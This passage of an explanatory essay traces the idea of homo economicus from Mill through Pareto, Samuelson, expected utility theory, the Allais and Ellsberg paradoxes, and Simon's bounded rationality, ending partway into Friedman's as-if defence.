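# Homo economicus in economics: origins, formal theory and critics within the discipline

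## The origins of economic man, 1836–1938

Homo economicus, or economic man, is the idealized agent of economic theory. He has definite aims, ranks his options consistently, and picks the best means to get what he wants. Economists use him to work out how buyers, sellers and workers would behave under given conditions, much as a physicist works out how a ball would roll on a surface without friction. Economists' assumptions about him have changed a good deal since the 1830s, and so have critics' objections.

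The name "economic man" covers three different claims: that people pursue their own interest, that their preferences are consistent, and that they can work out which option is best. None of these implies the others. A woman who gives half her income to a hospital, and would do so again in the same circumstances, is consistent without acting for her own gain. A greedy trader may contradict himself from one deal to the next. A delivery driver may want the shortest route through thirty towns but have no way to compute it. An argument that refutes one claim may not affect the other two, so it matters which of them an author was making.

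### Preference orderings and ordinal utility

A person's preferences are consistent in the sense used here if they form a preference ordering, which means they are complete and transitive. For someone choosing among tea, coffee and water, completeness means that for every pair of drinks, he prefers one or finds the two equally good. Transitivity means that if he prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, he also prefers tea to water. Leaving ties aside, he can answer the three questions (tea or coffee, coffee or water, tea or water) in eight ways. Six of these rank the drinks from best to worst. The other two are circular, for example tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, so they leave him with no best drink among the three.

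An economist can represent a person's ranking of options with numbers, called ordinal utilities. If the person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the economist can assign 1 to water, 2 to coffee and 3 to tea. The numbers 1, 10 and 100 would work equally well. They record only the order, so the jump from 10 to 100 does not mean that the person likes tea much more than coffee. No numbers can represent a circular ranking, in which the person also prefers water to tea, because tea's number would have to be larger than itself.

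Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Ivan Moscati's history of the subject, describes two stronger kinds of measurement. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences can be compared, so one can say that the step in utility from coffee to tea is twice the step from water to coffee. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one can say that tea has twice the utility of coffee. The economists who first put utility into equations thought they needed one of these stronger scales.

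### Mill's wealth-seeker

The concept of economic man did not originally involve numerical utility. In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), John Stuart Mill reprinted his 1836 article on the definition and method of political economy. Economists debating method returned to one passage in it for the rest of the century.

Mill thought that political economists could hardly ever experiment. To find out by direct comparison whether trade restrictions make a country poorer, an investigator would need two countries alike in everything except trade policy, and Mill saw no prospect of finding such a pair. He proposed instead that where several causes act together, the investigator should work out what each would do alone and then combine the results. Astronomers, similarly, had to know the separate laws of the centripetal and tangential forces before they could explain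 the motion of the planets.

Mill argued that political economists should isolate one cause, the desire for wealth. They should treat man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge the best means of obtaining it. He allowed two opposing motives, aversion to labour and the desire to enjoy costly indulgences now, because they always accompany the pursuit of wealth and hold it back, while other desires conflict with it only occasionally.

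Mill compared the economist's definition of man to Euclid's definition of a line as having length but no breadth. Nobody has ever drawn such a line, but the theorems are still useful. The economist's definition is arbitrary in the same way, and conclusions drawn from it are true only in the abstract. No political economist, Mill wrote, "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He limited the assumption to areas of life in which wealth is the main and acknowledged aim, because there it was closer to the truth than any equally simple assumption.

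To apply the theory to an actual case, an economist had to allow for what Mill called disturbing causes, the circumstances that the abstract science leaves out. He compared them to friction in mechanics, which at first seems to be an amount one must subtract by guesswork but turns out to have laws of its own. Some disturbing causes work through the desire for wealth but are too particular for the general theory. Others come from different laws of human nature, which belong to other sciences, so someone who has studied only political economy will fail when he tries to apply it.

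If an economist can blame every failed prediction on a disturbing cause, no fact will ever count against his theory. Mill partly answered this objection by telling economists to check their predictions against events wherever they could, and by allowing that a mismatch might show the basis of the whole argument to be insufficient. But he classed this checking as part of applying the science rather than part of the science itself, which left the definition of man fairly well protected from contrary evidence.

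Of the three claims, Mill assumed a particular aim and an ability to judge means. He hardly needed to assume consistency as well, since a man with a single end always prefers more of it to less. Once the counter-motives are included, however, consistency requires a rule for how much labour a given gain is worth, and the essay contains none.

### The name, and the charge of selfishness

Mill never used the phrase "economic man". His critics supplied it. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker wrote of "the economic man" in an 1874 review in *The Nation*, where he complained, mildly, that Mill's later writings did not keep to Mill's own definition. The Latin came from a harsher reader. Claudio Jannet, a French Catholic economist, wrote in 1878 that this "homo economicus" had no more existed than Rousseau's natural man. Jannet's complaint was that the English school had removed family, nation,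 custom and attachment to place from its picture of humanity, and he wanted economists to observe the family in place of the isolated individual. (That the creature did not exist was something Mill had conceded in 1836.)

Reference works and articles often credit the Latin term to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and his *Manual* of 1906. In *Requiem for Homo Economicus*, O'Boyle (2007) traced it to an 1889 textbook by Pareto's friend Maffeo Pantaleoni, and noted that Pareto himself had credited the mathematician Vito Volterra. Pareto evidently did not think he had coined it, since he wrote to Pantaleoni in 1891 to ask who had first considered the homo economicus. No reply survives. Jannet's use is eleven years older than Pantaleoni's and is the earliest that historians have found. An earlier one may yet turn up, since O'Boyle found "oeconomicus" on its own in a German textbook of 1826.

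Mill's man is also often wrongly called selfish. Mill assumed that people want wealth but left open what they want it for. Alfred Marshall, the leading Cambridge economist of the next generation, pointed out that the man who works hard and saves is generally doing it for his family. Adolf Held, secretary of an association of German social reformers, mistook the assumption for one of selfishness when he demanded in the 1870s that economists give up the premise that egoism alone moves people in their economic life. Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, adds that early critics portrayed Mill's figure as obsessed only with money, when Mill had also given him desires for leisure, luxury and sexual relations. The desire for sexual relations enters the 1836 essay only through the principle of population, which Mill named as one of the few corrections important enough to put into the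 theory itself.

Still, the critics' misreading was somewhat understandable. An economist who sets aside every motive except the desire for wealth and two motives that counteract it also sets aside affection and duty. A reader who forgets that this is a methodological simplification will think the economist is describing a selfish man.

### From pleasure to choice

The next generation changed what economic man pursued. William Stanley Jevons presented *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain", closely analogous to the mechanics of bodies at rest. Jevons's agent weighs small increments, working until the pain of a further hour equals the pleasure of what that hour's pay will buy. This turns Mill's aversion to labour into a quantity and supplies what Mill's essay lacked, the rate at which the agent trades labour for goods. Like Mill, Jevons left conscience,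 compassion and religion to other branches of knowledge. He called his theory the mechanics of human interest in the first edition and "the mechanics of utility and self-interest" in later ones, so his description of the science came to include a claim about the agent's aims.

Francis Edgeworth went further in the same direction with *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which took "the calculus of Feeling, of Pleasure and Pain" as its subject and treated man as a "pleasure machine". Amartya Sen would start his 1977 attack on economic man from this book. By the 1890s Edgeworth was writing dictionary entries in which the economic man maximizes a function of several variables.

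According to Moscati, as Lenfant reports, Jevons and his contemporaries understood measurement as physicists then did, as counting how many times a unit goes into the thing measured. Nobody had a unit of pleasure, the central quantity of the new theory, so by that standard no one could measure it.

In his 1889 textbook, Pantaleoni was the first to use the Latin name approvingly, and he tried to show that such a man was real. He defined economic man by the desire to get a given result with the smallest means, or the greatest result with given means. He then borrowed an argument from the philosopher Herbert Spencer that animals die out if they take pleasure in what harms them, or none in what keeps them alive. On this argument, the survivors over time are those that take pleasure in what preserves them and seek that pleasure efficiently. Pantaleoni classed a hermit's self-denial, accepting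 lower pay than one could get, and many forms of altruism as "anti-economic" acts that selection would eventually remove.

This argument is weak even if the biology is right. At most it explains why food is pleasant and burns are painful. It gives no reason to think that people calculate how to get the most pleasure, since a creature with good habits survives as well as one that calculates. Pantaleoni also expected conduct to fit the theory fully only in the future, so present mismatches could not count against it.

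Pareto read the book in 1891 and sent Pantaleoni a long letter of objections that July. He wrote that the pleasure-seeking homo economicus did not exist in nature. When people fail to behave as the theory predicts, he argued, economists should revise the theory rather than invoke anti-economic motives. Students of mechanics had done the same with elastic bodies, adding a theory of elasticity rather than an anti-mechanical force. Pareto also doubted that people who trade could calculate their degrees of utility before choosing, and thought they probably acted "more out of habit than reasoning". Finally, he said Pantaleoni should state openly his assumption that people fit their means to their ends by conscious will.

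Pareto took nine years to act on his own objections. In his *Cours* of 1896 he began by separating two meanings of "utility". Medicine, for example, is useful to a sick child even if the child hates it. He coined "ophelimity" for a thing's power to satisfy a felt desire, whether or not it does any good. This removed an ambiguity, but economic man was still maximizing pleasure.

In a 1900 summary of his new treatise, Pareto replaced pleasure as his starting point with what he called the fact of choice. He wrote that people's ability to choose "relieves us from having to examine the motives". His example was an ascetic who prefers ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner. A theorist of pleasure has to say that the blows please the ascetic more than the dinner would, which is either false or a play on words. Pareto needed only the fact that the man freely chooses the blows. Pantaleoni had treated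 his hermit as an anomaly that would die out, but Pareto counted the ascetic as an economic man. Economic man had changed from a pleasure machine into a machine for making choices, which makes the same choice whenever the circumstances are the same.

Removing motives from the theory also removed the claim about self-interest, but Pareto kept a version of the claim about competence through his distinction between logical and non-logical action. An action is logical when the connection the agent sees between means and end roughly matches the actual one. It is non-logical when the two differ widely, even if the action seems reasonable to the person doing it. Pareto thought people learn which means work by trying things, comparing the results with what they expected and adjusting, as a scientist does in a laboratory. He therefore confined pure economics to actions that people repeat often, such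 as everyday purchases, and left non-logical conduct to sociology. This position is easier to defend than Jevons's, but it covers less. A household learns from buying bread every week, but it buys a house only once or twice in a lifetime, so Pareto's reasoning gives little reason to expect that purchase to be logical.

Pareto did not fully abandon the idea of measured pleasure either. Lenfant notes that Pareto still assumed a person could compare the sizes of two improvements and judge, for instance, that moving from A to B is twice as preferable as moving from B to C. An ordering does not contain that information. The theory of market equilibrium did not require this assumption, and economists argued for decades about what would justify it.

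### Revealed preference

By the 1930s the theory of utility was in danger of becoming empty. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled the circular reasoning of some of its defenders. They said that people maximize utility, and when asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have behaved as they did unless doing so gave them the most satisfaction. Without the word "utility", this argument reduces to the claim that people do what they do.

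As a graduate student at Harvard, Paul Samuelson asked which records of prices and purchases could never occur if a consumer maximized utility, meaning that the consumer spent a limited income to get as high as possible in a fixed ordering. He published an answer in 1938. It led to the method of revealed preference, which infers a person's preferences from his choices. If he buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another, he has revealed that he prefers the one he bought.

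The consistency condition, which economists call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, says that such a preference must not reverse itself. Let a consumer buy basket $q^1$ at prices $p^1$ and a different basket $q^2$ at prices $p^2$, and write $p \cdot q$ for the cost of a basket at given prices. Then

$$\text{if } p^1 \cdot q^2 \le p^1 \cdot q^1, \text{ then } p^2 \cdot q^1 > p^2 \cdot q^2.$$

In words, if he could have afforded the second basket when he chose the first, he must have been unable to afford the first when he chose the second. Here is a pair of choices that breaks the rule.

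| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle of wine | Basket he buys | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 loaves, 4 bottles | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 loaves, 2 bottles | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 he could have bought the bread-heavy basket with money to spare, but he chose the wine-heavy one. In week 2 he did the opposite. No single ordering in which more is better than less can produce both choices, whatever his tastes or reasons. The theory is therefore refutable, unlike the circular version. But the refutation also assumes that his tastes stayed the same. If he had guests in the first week, the purchases make sense, and an observer could not learn about the guests from the price records alone.

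The Weak Axiom also compares only two baskets at a time. Samuelson found it adequate for two goods. With more goods, a buyer can pass every pairwise test and still have circular preferences among three baskets, as the drinker did with tea, coffee and water. Samuelson conjectured that a stronger axiom, forbidding circles of any length, would be adequate for any number of goods, but he could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950.

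Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, went through Samuelson's papers from the Harvard years and found that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. On that reading, Samuelson kept the preference ordering and used revealed preference to find out what it implies for observable purchases. Many people have instead read these developments as an attempt to remove mental states from economics.

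Samuelson's method dropped any claim that buyers calculate. He remarked in the lecture that a falling apple follows a path that solves a minimization problem, though no one supposes that the apple deliberates. A shopper whose purchases satisfy the axiom may likewise be acting on habit, as Pareto had suspected. The claim about aims had already been dropped. A miser, a saint and Pareto's ascetic could all pass the test, which Sen would later count against the method. The test also assumes that the buyer knows what is in each basket. Someone who buys a lottery ticket or insures a house does not know which outcome he will get, and a ranking of outcomes alone cannot determine what he should pay.

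## Expected utility: von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Allais, 1944–1961

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that someone buying a lottery ticket should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the ticket's expected utility. Economists took up the idea in the 1870s, but it had few supporters left by the early 1940s, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

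An average of ordinal utilities is meaningless. Suppose a drinker ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of tea or water averages 2, which makes it as good as coffee. If they are 100, 10 and 1, the same gamble averages 50.5, which makes it far better than coffee. Both sets of numbers record the same order, so the order cannot determine whether he should prefer the gamble to coffee.

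The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived expected utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They needed a value for strategies in which a player picks a move at random, and at first they simply used the formula. In an appendix to the second edition (1947), they derived it from assumptions about preferences.

### The axioms and the theorem

In this theory people have preferences over lotteries, such as a 0.6 chance of 500 francs and a 0.4 chance of nothing. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, sets out a simple version of the axioms, based on a 1952 paper by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage:

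- Preferences over lotteries form a preference ordering, so they are complete and transitive.
- Preferences are continuous. If someone prefers 500 francs to 100 and 100 to nothing, then some gamble between 500 and nothing is good enough for him to prefer it to a sure 100, and some other gamble is bad enough for him to prefer the 100.
- Preferences satisfy the independence axiom. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, and any number $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, he finds $p$ at least as good as $q$ exactly when he finds $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ at least as good as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.

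To see the appeal of independence, suppose a host tosses a coin. On tails the guest gets water, and on heads he gets tea or coffee, whichever he asked for beforehand. A guest who prefers tea to coffee should ask for tea, because on tails his request makes no difference. This reasoning would fail for goods consumed together, since someone may prefer tea to coffee in general but coffee with a particular cake. But the guest never gets the water and the tea together.

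The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ such that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \text{ is at least as good as } q \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

If $u$ does this, then so does $a u + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. The economist can choose the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale, and the person's preferences determine everything else.

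The proof relies most heavily on independence, yet independence does not appear as an axiom in the 1947 appendix. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, dates the modern kind of derivation to the early 1950s, when Jacob Marschak, and separately Herstein and Milnor, derived the formula from axioms on preferences. Samuelson disliked the appendix when he first read it, but then changed his mind and became one of the independence axiom's most energetic defenders.

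Few of these early authors separately stated another assumption in the mathematics, that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. For example, a coin toss for a ticket that has an even chance of paying 100 francs counts as a one-in-four chance of 100 francs. A person who does not see the two as equivalent can violate expected utility without violating independence.

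The axioms don't require a person to be selfish, since the outcomes can be anything he cares about, including a hospital's income. The axioms also don't require him to do any arithmetic. If his choices fit them, an observer can assign numbers to the outcomes so that he behaves as though he were maximizing their average. Of the three claims about economic man, the theorem uses only consistency, though it requires much more of it than the ordering of tea, coffee and water did.

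### Measuring utility

The theorem also provides a way to measure utility. Let the prizes be in millions of francs, and set $u(0)=0$ and $u(500)=1$. Then ask the person what chance of 500 he would find exactly as good as a sure 100. If he answers 0.6, the two options must have equal expected utility, so

$$u(100) = 0.6 \times u(500) + 0.4 \times u(0) = 0.6.$$

An economist can use this number, $u(100)=0.6$, to predict his other choices. Offered a 0.7 chance of 100 or a 0.4 chance of 500, he must take the first to satisfy the axioms, because $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ is more than 0.40. An economist who started from $u(0)=10$ and $u(500)=60$, instead of 0 and 1, would get $u(100)=40$ and make the same prediction.

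The axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers, and never how strongly, so we cannot conclude from 0.6 that the first 100 million adds more to our man's happiness than the next 400 million. He gives up a gamble worth 300 million on average for a sure 100 million. Perhaps 100 million would buy nearly everything he wants, or perhaps he hates taking chances, and 0.6 is consistent with both explanations. Mongin explains that most decision theorists came for this reason to reject the reading of utility as a measure of satisfaction, which several prominent economists of the time had held, perhaps including von Neumann and Morgenstern. To measure strength of preference, an economist would need a further axiom about comparisons of strength, and another to guarantee that the resulting scale agreed with $u$. John Harsanyi, who used expected utility to support utilitarianism, continued to hold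 that the numbers measure strength of preference.

### Savage's theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, as at a roulette table, but a merchant wondering whether a customer will pay has no such figures. Savage, an American statistician, extended the theory to such cases in 1954. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, second edition) describes a decision with three elements. States are the ways the world might be, consequences are what may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

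| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage allowed consequences to include the well-being of other people and even the will of God, so he too left the person's aims open.

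Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that this intuitive version is not one of Savage's axioms, because it relies on an idea of "knowing that" which his formal theory does not contain. The axiom it supports concerns acts that have the same consequence in some of the states. Replacing that shared consequence with another shared consequence must not change the person's preference between the acts.

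Savage inferred beliefs from bets. Suppose someone is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and an experimenter offers him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. The experimenter also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that wanting good eggs to eat does not influence his choice. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. One of Savage's axioms requires him to pick the same egg if the prize changes.

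One can turn "more probable" into a number by comparing the event with a lottery. Suppose a person would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on the winning ticket being among 60 out of 100, but would rather stake it on 61 tickets than on rain. His subjective probability of rain then lies between 0.60 and 0.61, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range. Once his probabilities are known, one can work out his utilities from his choices among acts, as before. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven axioms acts as if he were maximizing expected utility, using a single set of probabilities and a utility function. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may still assign different probabilities to the same event.

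Savage thought of the axioms mainly as a standard, and granted that they described behaviour only crudely. He wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency", as one uses logic to detect contradictions among one's beliefs. He also noticed that a person who satisfies them cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can settle. Such a person would have to know the ten-thousandth digit of π, whether or not he had calculated it.

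Taken to its limit, the theory implies that each person makes one decision in his life, choosing a complete plan for every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice they divide life into what he called small worlds, such as the omelet problem, and apply the theory inside each one. He could not give rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice depended on judgment and experience.

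Savage also found a technical difficulty with small worlds, where the things that count as consequences are themselves uncertain. A man who buys a convertible does not know whether he will get the sunny holiday that would make it worth having. If every prize in a series of bets is a convertible of some kind, and each is worth more to him in a fine summer, he will stake his prizes on a fine summer more readily than his beliefs warrant. His choices may satisfy all seven axioms, yet the probabilities an observer infers from them will be wrong. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he admitted that he had no workable test for it.

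Savage's project began in statistics and was not meant to reform economics. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who argued that a statistician decides what to do as well as drawing conclusions, and risks a loss if he is wrong. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that standard tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could have seen the result. Wald responded with a procedure in which the tester decides after every shot whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or fire again. Savage hoped to give the established techniques of statistics a similar basis in decision-making, using subjective probability. He failed, as he later acknowledged, because his theory was incompatible with many of them.

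Economists nevertheless adopted the theory as their definition of rational choice under uncertainty. Economic man now assigned probabilities to everything he did not know and used Bayes's rule to update them on new evidence. Marschak had already remarked, in a 1946 review of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that "to be an economic man, one must be a statistical man". Giocoli tentatively attributes the theory's success to the importance that economists already attached to consistency and to the transformation of American business schools after the war, neither of which is evidence that people choose as the theory describes.

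### Allais's choices

In May 1952 France's national research centre held a conference on risk in Paris. Savage presented a draft of his axioms, and Samuelson defended independence. Maurice Allais, a French economist who had trained as an engineer, led a small group of opponents. During a lunch break he asked Savage to make some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory. Mongin notes that the example does not appear in the conference discussions. Allais wrote it up that summer and published it in 1953.

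The example has two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose A over B, because they do not want to risk a sure fortune for the sake of a larger one. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is five times as large. For someone who maximizes expected utility, these choices imply

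$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0).$$

With $u(0)=0$ and $u(500)=1$ again, the first line becomes $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10$, so $u(100)$ must be greater than 10/11. The second becomes $0.10 > 0.11\,u(100)$, so $u(100)$ must be less than 10/11, which contradicts the first. A person with $u(100)=0.6$ should choose B and D, and a very cautious person, with $u(100)=0.95$, should choose A and C. Extreme caution alone therefore does not explain choosing A and D.

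In his book Savage admitted that he had chosen A and D, and that he still felt the attraction of both. He then redrew the problem as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. (He used dollar prizes in the same proportions.)

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore considered only the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a sure 100 for a ten-in-eleven chance of 500. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for A, switched from D to C, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

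Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning and find it coherent, but they add that it gives little support to economists who want to correct other people's errors. The contradiction shows only that at least one of the two choices has to change. Savage had to consult his own taste to find out which, and someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven would have given up A instead.

In using the ticket table, Savage also assumed what Allais disputed, that a person should judge the options column by column. Allais argued that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. A person may value eleven chances of winning 100 million differently when the other 89 chances also pay 100 million, which makes the prize certain, than when the other 89 pay nothing. This answers the coin-toss defence of independence. The guest never gets tea and water together, but before the toss he faces both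 possibilities, and he may care whether they add up to certainty. Savage's reply works for someone who sees the table and agrees that certainty should not matter in itself, but it gives anyone who still disagrees no reason to change their mind.

### The rational man and the real man

Mongin shows from the proceedings of the Paris conference that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not "the real man", although textbooks usually present his example as experimental evidence against expected utility. Nearly everyone at the conference, apart from Friedman, agreed that expected utility described real people poorly. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as a description and defended it only as a standard of rationality.

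Allais wanted to show that expected utility failed as a standard of rational choice too. He accepted that a rational person has a preference ordering, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers one lottery over another if it gives him a lower chance of reaching every level of prize, but these requirements do not imply expected utility. To find out whether rationality requires anything more, he proposed studying the choices of people whom everyone regards as rational, and he maintained that very prudent ones choose A and D. It is hard to identify rational people without already relying on a theory of rational choice. In the 1970s a few of his followers tried to do so by asking subjects for their reasons as well as their choices.

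The frequency of this pattern matters less to that argument than to the theory's use as a description. Allais began polling people in 1952 but did not publish the results until 1979. Of the 101 respondents whose answers he analysed, 46 per cent violated expected utility on this example, but he had not sampled them systematically. Five studies published between 1968 and 1979 were more careful. They had between 19 and 72 subjects each, almost all of them students, and found violation rates of 27 to 61 per cent. Most of the rates fell between 27 and 42 per cent, so in most of these samples the majority chose consistently with expected utility. The highest rate came from Kahneman and Tversky, who had chosen their numbers to bring out the effect.

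The violations do not look random, however. Careless subjects should choose B and C about as often as A and D, but nearly all the inconsistent subjects choose A and D. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, who varied the amounts and probabilities systematically, found that the effect depends on the relative size of the prizes, not their absolute size. The effect also persisted when they replaced the sure prize with a risky one, so a liking for certainty cannot be the whole explanation.

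Another of Allais's examples produces even more violations. In a simple version, a person chooses between a sure 100 and a 0.9 chance of 500, and then between a 0.1 chance of 100 and a 0.09 chance of 500. The chances in the second choice are one-tenth of those in the first, so under expected utility both choices depend on whether $u(100)$ exceeds 0.9. Many people take the sure 100 and then the 0.09 chance of 500.

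These experiments are evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they do not prove that independence is at fault. The derivation also assumes that people treat two-stage and one-stage lotteries as equivalent, and some subjects may not. Most decision theorists have blamed independence, partly because, as Mongin observes, alternative theories are easier to develop mathematically if they keep the assumption about two-stage lotteries.

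### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's example assumes that people know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, published one in which they do not. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
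|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People usually prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Each time they take the option whose chances they know, one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. Suppose that such a person has subjective probabilities $P$ for the three colours. The preference for red over black implies $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The other preference implies

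$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides gives $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Changing the utilities does not help, because every bet pays either 100 or nothing.

The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the other two bets both pay 100. The two pairs differ only in this shared result, which under the principle should not affect the choice, just as tickets 12 to 100 should not in Savage's table. The urn is a more serious problem for Savage's theory than Allais's lotteries are, because Savage had defined a person's degrees of belief by the bets that person makes, and someone who bets in the usual way on this urn has no such degrees of belief.

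Ellsberg had tried examples of this kind on colleagues at RAND and economists at Harvard. Many of them kept to their choices after thinking the axioms over, whereas Savage had changed his in the case of Allais's lotteries. Savage never published an analysis of the urn. In private letters he did not deny that he too deliberately violated his axioms when he considered the urn. He was willing to consider revising them, but only if someone offered an alternative worked out in the same formal detail, and Ellsberg did not have one.

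## Limits of calculation and departures from the axioms: Simon, Kahneman and Tversky, 1955 to now

Savage admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by applying his theory in full. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, wanted a theory of what people do instead. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with what existing theories demand of people. They must be able to list every possible outcome of each option, so nothing unanticipated can happen. They must also rank all the outcomes by value and know which outcome each option will bring, or at least the probabilities.

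Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations, or could perform them, in choices of any complexity. He had no experiments, so he relied on introspection and everyday experience, and he conceded that the unconscious might decide better than the conscious mind. He thought it reasonable to look for a different account until someone produced evidence for the usual one.

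Simon proposed replacing homo economicus with an agent who has only the information and computing capacity that people actually have. The term for this, "bounded rationality", first appeared in a book he published two years later, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024).

### Satisficing

Simon's main example is a man selling his house who considers any price of $15,000 or more acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer that reaches $15,000. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology, and later called the procedure satisficing.

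Simon argued that a seller who would be satisfied with either $16,000 or $25,000 may never have both offers in front of him, so a rational preference for the larger one may not help him choose. He still has to decide the lowest offer he will accept. In an appendix, Simon calculated that the seller should refuse any offer below what he can expect, on average, from waiting.

Suppose a dealer is certain to pay a seller $14,000 on the last day, and on each earlier day one offer arrives, equally likely to be $12,000 or $16,000. On the day before the last, the seller should take $16,000 and refuse $12,000, which gives him an average of $15,000. One day earlier he should therefore refuse anything under $15,000, and a day before that, anything under $15,500. This calculation requires him to know the chances of every offer on every future day. Simon thought a seller without that knowledge would start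 with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust.

In other choices, the aspiration level also rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when he has trouble finding any. Simon called this a "vague principle", but it explains why a search usually ends, since someone who has asked for too much will eventually settle for something he can get. A more persistent person may instead keep his standard and look at a wider range of options.

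Simon rejected the argument that satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of search included, because he thought people generally don't know what further search would cost or what it would bring. He agreed that if they did know, an economist could calculate how persistent they ought to be.

Simon suggested that chess players choose moves in a similar way in the middle of a game. White picks out some positions that are clearly won, looks for a move that might lead to one, and examines Black's possible replies. If a reply spoils the plan, White tries another move. Once he finds a good move, he does not look for a better one. Simon estimated that sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. When he followed this procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. This rough trial measured how much work the procedure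 saves but did not test how good the resulting moves were.

Simon mainly attacked the claim that people can work out which option is best, but his theory also weakens the claim that their preferences are consistent. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have an aspiration level for each and no way to trade one against another, so his ranking is incomplete. Someone who reads down a list of flats and takes the first satisfactory one may choose a different flat if the list is reversed. An observer using revealed preference would infer contradictory tastes from the two choices.

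### Friedman's as-if defence

Milton Friedman had already defended the usual theory in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could solve the equations for the paths of the balls, though he may know no mathematics. Firms likewise behave as if they maximized profits, because those that fall far short tend to go out of business. Samuelson used a falling apple to make a similar point about shoppers. But the billiard player's skill comes from long practice, which most people who sell a house don't have.

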